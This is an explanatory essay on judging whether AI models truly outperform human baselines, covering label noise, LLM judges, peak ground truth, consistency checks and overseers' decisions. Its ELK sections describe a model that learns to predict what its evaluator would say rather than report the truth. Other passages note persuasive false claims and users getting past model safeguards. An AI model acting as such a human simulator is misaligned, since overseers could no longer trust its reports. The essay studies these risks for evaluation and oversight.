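Psychologists noticed this effect long before modern machine learning. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's results on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed about half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic.

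For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores that best predicted that person's ratings. The formulas did not use the diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted them better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did better than the psychologists.

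The formulas did better because they were consistent. A psychologist may be tired or distracted and rate the same profile differently on another day, while a formula always gives the same rating. But a formula loses any sound judgement that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg derived an equation that separates these two effects. With the average values in these data, the formulas gained about 0.072 from consistency and lost about 0.046 from the missing judgement, leaving an advantage of about 0.03.

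The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting a formula could add little. The best individual psychologist, at 0.39, also beat the typical formula, so here too the result depends on which human baseline one uses.

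One weakness of this study is that the diagnoses were also human judgements. Goldberg cites an earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that avoids this problem, because the experimenters had invented the rule that people had to learn. After long training, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, while the answers from a formula that imitated this person correlated 0.89. Goldberg also quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula that imitates them will reproduce it.

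### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In chess, the result of a game shows who played better, so researchers don't need human labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online games. The models were given only the moves and results, not the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500.

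The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three of its lower levels. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, which made them stronger than every player they had learned from. The third did not exceed the players in its training data.

The effect appeared only when the models chose their moves at a low temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choices. Suppose that in some position, 60% of players find the best move and the others make various blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned this pattern also blunders 40% of the time. Near zero, it always makes the most popular move, which here is the best one. (If 60% of players fell into the same trap, the model would fall into it every time.)

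Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of experts can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it can, if always choosing the most popular move gives a better result than the best expert gets. They also found that lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The improvement seems to come more from avoiding a few serious blunders than from playing slightly better throughout.

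The other condition is that the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes more random errors, but that this isn't how a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000. In support of this, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets that included stronger players.

This explanation fits, but it is based on only three models. Perhaps a small network that never sees the board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from. That would also explain why the first two models stopped there.

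Zhang and colleagues stress that they found a way to remove errors and did not find evidence that a model can invent solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Removing errors was still enough to make two of the models stronger than all their teachers.

### What agreement alone can certify

When researchers have only human labels, they must infer accuracy from how often people and models agree. Xu and colleagues worked out how to do this with two limits, one on the people's accuracy and one on the model's.

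The limit for the people comes from the fact that two annotators always agree on a question with one correct answer when both are right. If each is right 90% of the time, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they must agree on at least 81% of questions. Turning this around, an agreement rate of 81% means that their average accuracy is at most 90%. For a group of annotators,

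average human accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement).

In the strict version of this limit, the mean includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit higher. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate version that leaves out this self-agreement. The approximate version is sound if the annotators are equally accurate, and it gets close to the strict version when there are many annotators.

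The limit for the model is the lower bound on accuracy described earlier, using the annotators' pooled labels (such as their majority vote) as the reference. The model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with those labels, provided that when a label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

If the lower limit on the model's accuracy is above the upper limit on the people's average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues made this comparison on SNLI, a test with 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The approximate upper limit on their average accuracy was 87.9%, and the strict one was 90.4%. The best model, SemBERT, agreed with the pooled labels on 91.9% of the pairs.

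The reported confidence that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator is at least 0.9999, but that figure depends on the approximate limit. With the strict limit, the same formula gives only about 0.7. On a test of 1,821 film-review sentences, the confidence that the best model was more accurate than the average annotator was 0.62 even with the approximate limit.

These confidence figures account for chance in the choice of test items, but they depend on the assumptions being true. The assumption about the model is the more doubtful one, because a model trained on people's labels may have learned the errors that remain after pooling.

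Suppose that 20% of the questions on a large yes-or-no test contain a trap. Each person falls into it 80% of the time, independently of the others, and everyone gets the remaining questions right. Five people label each question, and the key is their majority vote. A model trained on labels like these learns to give the popular answer every time:

| | Limit calculated from agreement | True accuracy |
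|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | At most 97.4% | 84% |
| Model | At least 98.8% | 80% |

According to the calculation, the model is better than the people, but it is actually four points worse. The limit for the people is correct, even in its strict version. The limit for the model is wrong by almost 19 points, because the model fell into the trap wherever the majority did. People who avoid the trap one time in five are right more often than a model that never avoids it. A bigger test would only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion.

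Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on pictures in which people had to name the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held, but the test was easy for the assumption about the model. Their models had apparently learned from computer-generated pictures with known correct answers, so they could not have picked up the annotators' mistakes. The SNLI models, however, had learned from human labels.

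Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers and testing the assumptions on it. The items to check are those where the pooled label is wrong. If the model repeats the wrong label on most of them, its agreement with the labels can't certify that it is better than the people it was compared with.

### Training on patients' pain

An outcome measure is evidence of correctness that comes from events or proofs rather than anyone's labels. It is stronger evidence than agreement with annotators because a model can't raise its score by copying their mistakes. The bloggers' own reports of their gender served the same purpose in the experiment on identifying authors. Many tasks have no such measure, so people have to judge answers without a better reference.

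Researchers can also train a model on outcomes instead of labels. In Goldberg's data, a formula fitted to the diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. However, Goldberg calculated the 0.46 on the same patients used to fit the formula.

In 2021, US researchers used this approach on X-rays of people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Radiologists normally grade the severity of the disease from 0 to 4, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. A network trained only to reproduce the radiologists' grades might have become more consistent than a radiologist, but its training would not have rewarded it for detecting signs of pain that the grades ignore.

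The network learned from about 25,000 observations of 2,877 patients, and the researchers tested it on 1,295 others. To make the comparison fair, they converted the radiologists' grades into the best pain predictions they could. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, while those based on the grades explained 10%. The network still did better when the researchers reduced its predictions to five levels, so its advantage didn't come only from a finer scale.

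The results also help explain why Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43% of this gap, while differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to be related to something visible in the X-rays that the standard grades miss. Based on the grades alone, most of it had seemed to have causes outside the knee.

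This is good evidence that the network extracted more information about pain from the X-rays than the grades contain. It doesn't show that the network is better than radiologists at predicting pain, because the radiologists graded damage to the joint and nobody asked them to predict pain. Pain also depends on many things that don't appear in an X-ray, so even the network left 84% of the variation unexplained.

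The researchers couldn't establish which features of the knee the network used, and they say others need to repeat the test in different populations. A version of the network trained on data with no Black patients explained much less of the racial gap than versions trained on equally large but more diverse data.

The study also did not test whether using the network would help patients. If doctors used its predictions in place of the usual grades, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. To find out whether those patients would benefit from surgery, a separate trial would need to measure their health afterwards.

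### Counting donations

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by what people do after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour plus prizes for the best performers.

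Participants exchanged text messages with either the AI or a canvasser, without being told which. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers', but that ratio is less certain than the difference, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect is wide, from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

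The baseline is strong because these were experienced professionals raising money for a cause they knew. Hackenburg and colleagues also registered their main comparison in advance. In their other experiments, which measured political attitudes, the AI beat ordinary people, canvassers and successful competitive debaters. They estimated each person's effect separately in two of those experiments, and the AI beat even the best person, a debater who shifted attitudes by 9.9 points compared with the AI's 13.9.

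The AI still had an important advantage in speed and length. In the first attitude experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In a later version, the AI had to write at about the debaters' speed and length, and it did no better than coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

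The AI's advantage on attitudes seems to come from how much it can say in a short time. That helps in text chats but may not carry over to spoken conversation, where the AI can't deliver several hundred words at once. The researchers didn't report a similar speed limit in the donation experiment, so we don't know whether the canvassers would have done as well as a slower AI.

The comparison is also limited because the participants were strangers to the persuaders, had signed up for online studies and were deciding what to do with £1. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 bonus and could not detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. An AI that is better at this task may not be better at getting regular donations or at persuading people who already trust someone else.

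A model can also persuade people without being right. In the attitude experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants largely couldn't tell them apart. If the outcome had been how much people believed the AI, a high score would have been poor evidence that its answers were correct.

### A computer-checked proof

Mathematics allows a much stricter test. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. The system proved that it can, because the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time even if the force acting on the fluid is smooth.

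OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One checking tool for Lean guarantees that any proof it accepts establishes exactly the given statement, uses only the permitted axioms and has passed Lean's core checking program. This guarantee depends on the core program having no bugs, among other assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs.

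For a proof like this, a model has no answer key to copy or grader to impress. Removing random errors from human answers can't easily explain the result either, since nobody had published a solution. Two mathematicians had been working on a related problem at the same time, and OpenAI says it can't completely rule out that data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI considers this unlikely, and the model's proof differs significantly from theirs.

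The proof shows that the system solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, but not that one copy of the model is better than one mathematician. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 AI agents running at once, and the solution came 88 hours after the first agents were launched. OpenAI's staff also helped direct the work. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents, then passed these on to other groups. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes.

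We also can't work out how often the system succeeds from one solved problem. OpenAI had started the agents on all the open Millennium problems and announced the one they solved. Its researchers had been open about earlier failures. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had tried other major problems "without success". To estimate a success rate, we would need a list of every problem the system had attempted and how much computing power it used on each.

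Further results make it unlikely that Navier–Stokes was a fluke. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that some algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Their proofs appeared about four hours apart, and both included versions a computer can check. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. If he is right, these models did more than remove errors from what people already knew.

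These results are strong evidence that the model is better at finding proofs than the people it was compared with, at least with this much computing power. They are weaker evidence about tasks where a computer can't check the answer, including other parts of a mathematician's job like deciding which problems are worth solving.

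## Judging a model that is more accurate than its judge

Once a model is more accurate than its reference, improving can lower its score. When it gives the right answer where the reference is wrong, its answer is marked wrong, so a less accurate model that copies the reference's mistakes can score higher.

### When the better model scores lower

Here are four models on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, scored against a reference that is right on 900 of them:

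| Model | Truly correct answers | Matches where the reference is right | Matches where the reference is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 850 | 850 | 100 | 95% |
| Model A | 920 | 900 | 80 | 98% |
| Model B | 960 | 900 | 40 | 94% |
| Perfect model | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 90% |

The perfect model comes last. The imitator has the lowest true accuracy of the four but outranks both the perfect model and model B.

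Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on yes-or-no questions the ranking is completely reversed if every model is right wherever the reference is right. The score is then r + (1 − a), the reference's accuracy plus the model's error rate, so each additional point of true accuracy lowers the score by a point. Models A and B and the perfect model meet this condition. Real models nearly meet it, because a better classifier is usually right on most of the items that a worse one gets right.

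Dorner and colleagues also tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time, as the answer key for the ten best models of mid-2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not completely reversed.

The number of errors in the reference matters less than whether the models share them. If the reference's errors in the table were unrelated to the models', model A would score 83.6% and model B 86.8%, so they would be ranked correctly. Dorner and colleagues found that an answer key that was only 60% correct, with random errors in the rest, kept the MMLU ranking almost intact.

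Missing labels can penalise a better model too. In object detection, a program has to find every car or pedestrian in a photograph, and if it finds a car that the annotators missed, the test counts a false alarm. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared the original labels of several such tests with refined ones. On two of the tests, large models that had not been trained on either set of labels scored higher against the refined labels, presumably because those included objects the first annotators had missed.

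### The answer key as a ceiling for search engines

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) applies this argument to search engines. To test a search engine, evaluators need a list of the documents relevant to each query. In TREC, an annual evaluation run by NIST, a person judges the top results from all the participating systems, and unjudged documents count as irrelevant.

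A system gets the highest possible score by ranking every document on the list of those judged relevant above all the others. If it finds a relevant document that is missing from the list, it loses marks. When a language model draws up the list, no system can score higher than that model, and Soboroff expects newer and better models to look worse than it.

In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the human judgements with documents picked at random from the systems' top results, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Systems scored well against the random picks mostly by finding what the others had found, while the best systems stood out by finding documents that the others missed.

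Soboroff concludes that superhuman scores on benchmarks are just measurement error, but that is too strong as a general rule. Soboroff's argument sets a ceiling on scores, and people in a human baseline usually score below that ceiling, so a model can outscore them without exceeding it. Soboroff allows for this when the people taking the test did not write the key, as in a standardised exam. An imperfect key can also correctly rank systems that score below the ceiling. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that people disagree about which documents are relevant, but that their disagreement doesn't change the order of the systems.

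A language model can also be a useful judge if it has an advantage over the systems it judges. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that the judge might have more information, or might need too much computing power to be practical as a search engine. Soboroff accepts the point about information, since a model trained on human judgements for the same queries, for example, can fairly judge systems that had no access to them. Soboroff is less convinced by the point about computing power, because better hardware and smaller models should eventually make the judge practical as a search engine.

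### Peak ground truth

In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) define peak ground truth, a term modelled on peak oil, as the point after which matching the annotations more closely stops improving a model's real performance. Beyond that point, the model can match them more closely only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

The examples come mainly from medical imaging, where experts outline tumours or cells. In fluorescence microscopy, a nerve cell looks larger or smaller depending on the brightness threshold someone chose. A program that matches the expert's outline more closely may have learned the threshold without learning anything more about the cell.

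Kofler and colleagues propose that the peak probably lies above the measured agreement between annotators and below an annotator's measured agreement with their own earlier labels. They take a score above the second figure as a sign that the model is fitting noise.

This is not a reliable sign, because the model in Richie and colleagues' simulations passed both figures just by always giving the more likely answer. Kofler and colleagues acknowledge that errors the annotators share also make both figures too high.

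The peak isn't a single score either. In the table above, models A and B are both more accurate than the imitator, but A scores higher than the imitator, while B, the most accurate of the three, scores lower. The idea is a good reason to distrust small gains on a test with noisy labels, but a developer can't use the two agreement figures to decide when to stop.

### How many true labels a judge can save

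Evaluators increasingly use a language model to mark other models' answers. This is cheap, but the judge makes mistakes, so evaluators often correct for its bias. They have experts mark a small random sample of the same answers, then subtract the judge's average error on that sample from the overall score. If the judge passes 88% of all answers, and its pass rate on the sample is five percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected pass rate is 83%.

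The corrected figure is right on average, but it still varies by chance with the expert sample. The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many answers the judge marks.

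An example shows where the limit comes from. A model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and its judge makes 100 mistakes in marking the answers. These mistakes do the least harm if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones:

1. All 800 answers that the judge passed are right, so they add no uncertainty.
2. Half of the 200 answers that it failed are right, so they are as uncertain as coin tosses.
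3. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. Without the judge, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the failed answers vary, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.
4. The evaluators therefore still need 0.05/0.09, or about 56%, of the expert labels.

For a model with true accuracy a, the share of labels still needed is at least 1/(2a), which is always more than half. A very accurate model makes few errors, and a judge that makes as many mistakes itself can't identify them reliably. Most judges will do worse than the one in the example. If that judge had missed 50 of the wrong answers and marked 50 right ones wrong, the evaluators would need 80% of the labels.

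The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the experts mark a random sample, and that the correction is right on average whatever errors the judge makes. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. An auditor may also do better by sending the experts more of the answers that the judge marked wrong.

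In practice, the savings were often much smaller than half. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead increased the saving, but not beyond the limit when the model was better than its judge.

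A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't guarantee any saving. If a model is right on 90% of answers, a judge that passes a random 90% of them will give the correct verdict on about 82%, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model but not the other, which can create a false difference between their scores.

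Some biases are easier to correct because they follow a simple pattern, such as favouring whichever of two answers comes second. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a cheap judge found 50% of the top items in a ranking, while a more expensive judge found all of them. Correcting the cheap judge's bias raised its share to 61%, and combining this with a more careful choice of which pairs to compare raised it to 82%.

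### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge may fail to notice a model's mistakes because it would have made them too. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

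Judges' preference for models from their own family doesn't fully explain this. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Artificial Analysis found little bias among its judges of legal work, but it checked only whether they favoured their own families, so it could have missed this wider effect.

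Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued since their study, which used models from 2024, choosing a judge from another company protects evaluators less than it used to.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

A model trained on a judge's labels could learn to give true answers, or it could learn to predict what the judge would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. A thief could steal the diamond and put a fake picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI would have to represent the trick somehow, but a person who saw only the footage would think the diamond was safe.

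The developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on questions that people have already answered. Christiano and colleagues describe two things it could learn. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has inferred about the vault into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Both give the same answers when people's answers are right.

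When people's answers are wrong in a predictable way, only the human simulator matches them. If a fake picture fools the labellers in 50 of 1,000 cases, the simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 95%, so training favours the simulator. A perfect score on labels known to be partly wrong is therefore strong evidence that a model is predicting the labels, unless it has memorised them. Careless slips don't favour either model, because neither can predict them.

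Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a model "robustly capable" if its answers earn the highest possible reward however its circumstances change. They prove that every such model ends up simulating the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict. No real model is that good, so the theorem describes what training rewards rather than what every trained model does.

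They also prove that a training method that uses only the model's answers can't guarantee an honest model, even with correct labels, if the evaluator makes mistakes outside the training data. For example, engineers might label simple programs perfectly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. A model trained on the simple programs could learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineers' labels, and it would get full marks either way.

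One objection is that the truth may be easier to learn. The AI in the vault has already worked out what happened, and putting that into words might take less effort than also simulating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but worry that it could fail for some AI systems. If the AI represents the vault as billions of particles, finding the diamond among them could be harder than predicting what a person would say about a video.

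They looked for changes to training that would favour the direct translator, but kept finding ways for the simulator to get around them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new ideas, describes another example, a proposal to reward models whose answers vary more, because a human simulator would give the same answer whenever the footage looked the same. But a simulator could fake this variety by choosing at random among the events that fit the footage.

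Experiments give some support to both sides. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes in the weak-to-strong experiments, but on ImageNet the large model NASNet shared more errors with the labels than smaller models did. Even if the truth is easier to learn, that advantage has to outweigh the points a model loses when it contradicts wrong labels, and this gets harder as predictable mistakes become more common.

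### Looking for contradictions

A judge can spot some mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of the figures is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, as long as castling isn't possible. But across 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 about 20% of the time and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In a position from a master-level game, Leela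 gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

Giving Leela eight times as much search made these failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer. But when Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm designed to find contradictions, it found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. A model that rarely fails on random positions can therefore still have many more failures that an opponent could look for.

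The forecasts came from GPT-4, which is much older than today's models. Its answers to a question and to the opposite question clearly contradicted each other in 10.9% of cases. In 58.8% of cases, its forecasts clearly violated Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. These inconsistencies showed that some of the forecasts were wrong before the outcomes were known. In the legal test, the older GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made their criminal records worse.

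A model's contradictions give a minimum error rate. If it contradicts itself on 10% of pairs of yes-or-no questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. They don't give a maximum, because a model can be consistently wrong. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator could also learn to keep its answers consistent if training rewarded this.

Improving a model on one check doesn't necessarily help with the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, clear contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But clear contradictions between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model's results are more informative on checks that its developers didn't use to improve it.

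### Giving the judge help

Another remedy is to improve the judge. A second model can point out possible flaws in an answer, or two models can argue for opposite answers in front of the judge, a method known as debate. Both methods rely on a flaw being easier to recognise than to find.

The work of Dorner and colleagues suggests that if help reduces the judge's mistakes to a fifth of the model's, the maximum saving in expert labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. The maximum doesn't change if help improves the judge but leaves it less accurate than the model.

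The main danger is that the helper persuades the judge of something false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, but nobody was arguing the other side, a problem debate is supposed to fix. Soboroff suggests having a language model watch for human assessors' mistakes, but warns against simply asking the assessors whether they meant the opposite, because people trust computers too readily.

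Debate also depends on one model detecting the error. If both models make the same error, neither is likely to point it out, and the findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that shared errors will become more common as models improve. Christiano and colleagues see debate as a way to break a task into pieces that people can understand, so it helps less with tasks that can't be broken down this way.

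Researchers can test an assisted judge on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. The test should include helpers that argue for wrong answers. If honest help raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 85%, but misleading help lowers it to 50%, the judge is mostly following the helper.

### Spending a few true labels well

A few true labels can correct a ranking that many faulty ones got wrong. If model B from the first table is right on every question that model A gets right, the two models give different answers to only 40 of the 1,000 questions, and the other 960 can't affect which model is ahead.

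Experts therefore need to settle only the 40 questions on which the models differ, and they will find that B is right on all of them. Even six of the 40, chosen at random, would be fairly good evidence, because if the two models were equally accurate, one or the other would be right on all six only about 3% of the time.

This shortcut works only for comparing the two models. To estimate either model's accuracy, the experts still need a random sample of all the questions, as in an audit of the key.

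True labels can also help distinguish a truthful model from one that predicts its judge's answers. The useful questions are ones that the judge predictably gets wrong and whose correct answers experts have established. On 20 such yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers correctly would match the judge on none, while a perfect simulator of the judge would match on all 20.

Experts can supply true labels only for questions that somebody can settle, and those may be easier than the questions for which people most need the model. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem applies here too, because a model could be truthful wherever experts can check and still predict what the judge would say elsewhere. For some questions, such as forecasts, the outcome eventually provides the answer. For others, such as whether a very long program has a hidden flaw, the answer may come only after the flaw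 has caused damage.

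## What to do with the result

Suppose a new model outscores expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Its developer has to decide whether to restrict what the model will answer, whether to keep training it on the experts' labels, and whether to let it check other models' work. The score can justify restricting the model's answers even if it gives little reason to trust the model.

### How each explanation changes the decision

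The table is a starting point for an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for these decisions. The second column applies if the test measures a dangerous skill.

| Why the score is above the ceiling | Treat the dangerous skill as present? | Keep training on the reference? | Rely on the model as labeller, monitor or judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck or a weak human baseline | Yes, if the model is still near expert level | Yes | Not on this evidence |
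| Errors shared with the reference | Yes, until rescoring rules it out | After correcting the labels | No |
| Metric artefact or cheating | Yes, until a repaired test rules it out | After repairing the scoring | No |
| Contamination | Yes, until new questions rule it out | Yes, but test on other questions | No |
| Real superiority | Yes | Only while checks against true answers show improvement | Yes, for the kind of item tested, with random checks |
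| Not yet known | Yes | Pause until an audit | No |

The second column has a "yes" in every row because explaining the excess doesn't show that the skill is missing. If a one-point lead over virologists turns out to be luck, the model is still about as good as virologists. If a model scores 70% on leaked questions and 60% on new ones, contamination explains ten points, but 60% may still be far above the experts' score. An overseer should be reassured only by a low score on a sound test.

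### Unequal burdens of proof

An overseer should demand less evidence for a precaution than for trust, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous skill. Precautions cost C whether or not it does, and they prevent a loss of L if it does. They are worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

If the loss is 50 times the cost, a probability above 2% is enough.

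Now suppose the overseer is considering letting the model approve other models' work without human checks. Here p is the probability that the model is as good as its score suggests. Relying on it brings a gain of G if it is and a loss of L if it isn't, so reliance makes sense only when

p > L/(L + G).

If the loss is 50 times the gain, the overseer should be more than 98% sure that a high score is genuine before trusting the model. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the score is genuine should therefore take precautions and withhold trust. These decisions are consistent because they rest on the same probability and differ only in the consequences of being wrong.

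The rule also helps with a conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to explain away an alarming score and to accept a flattering one. If it bears the burden of proof in both cases, it has a reason to run the missing experiment.

Critics can reply that false alarms also do harm. Restricting answers about biology hinders students, doctors and vaccine researchers, who vastly outnumber would-be attackers. Staff who have seen many false alarms may ignore the next one. A developer who expects a high score to bring burdensome restrictions may avoid running the test.

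Precautions may not work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of participants with access to AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If a precaution prevents only a fifth of the loss, the probability needed to justify it rises from 2% to 10% in the example.

These are good reasons to weigh the downsides of a precaution carefully, but not to wait for proof that the skill is real. An overseer can often limit the downsides by choosing a narrow precaution that is easy to reverse. Asking users to identify themselves before they get detailed help with dangerous viruses is much less disruptive than withholding the model from everyone, and the developer can drop the requirement if the model scores low on a better test.

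The objection is stronger when the precaution is burdensome and hard to undo. If the loss it would prevent is only three times the burden of taking it, the overseer needs the probability of that loss to be above one third, and a score with several untested explanations may not justify a probability that high.

### When models outscored virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that the best reasoning model in the original study outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities, and that the experts averaged 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, so they worked under better conditions than the doctors who had no textbooks.

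Virologists who score 22.2% may still judge most individual statements in their field correctly. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the expert gets all five right only about 22% of the time.

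This scoring rule can also make a lead look larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar test on which experts scored 31% and the best model 61%. With five independent statements per question, those scores would correspond to judging about 79% and 91% of the statements correctly. The model leads by either measure, but saying it scored twice as high as the experts may overstate the difference in knowledge.

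Expert baselines show how much a model knows, but a safety decision also depends on how much the model helps non-experts, which researchers call uplift. Zhang and colleagues measured uplift by giving virology questions to novices, who scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet. The novices with AI did better than the experts, but only ten people took the written tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

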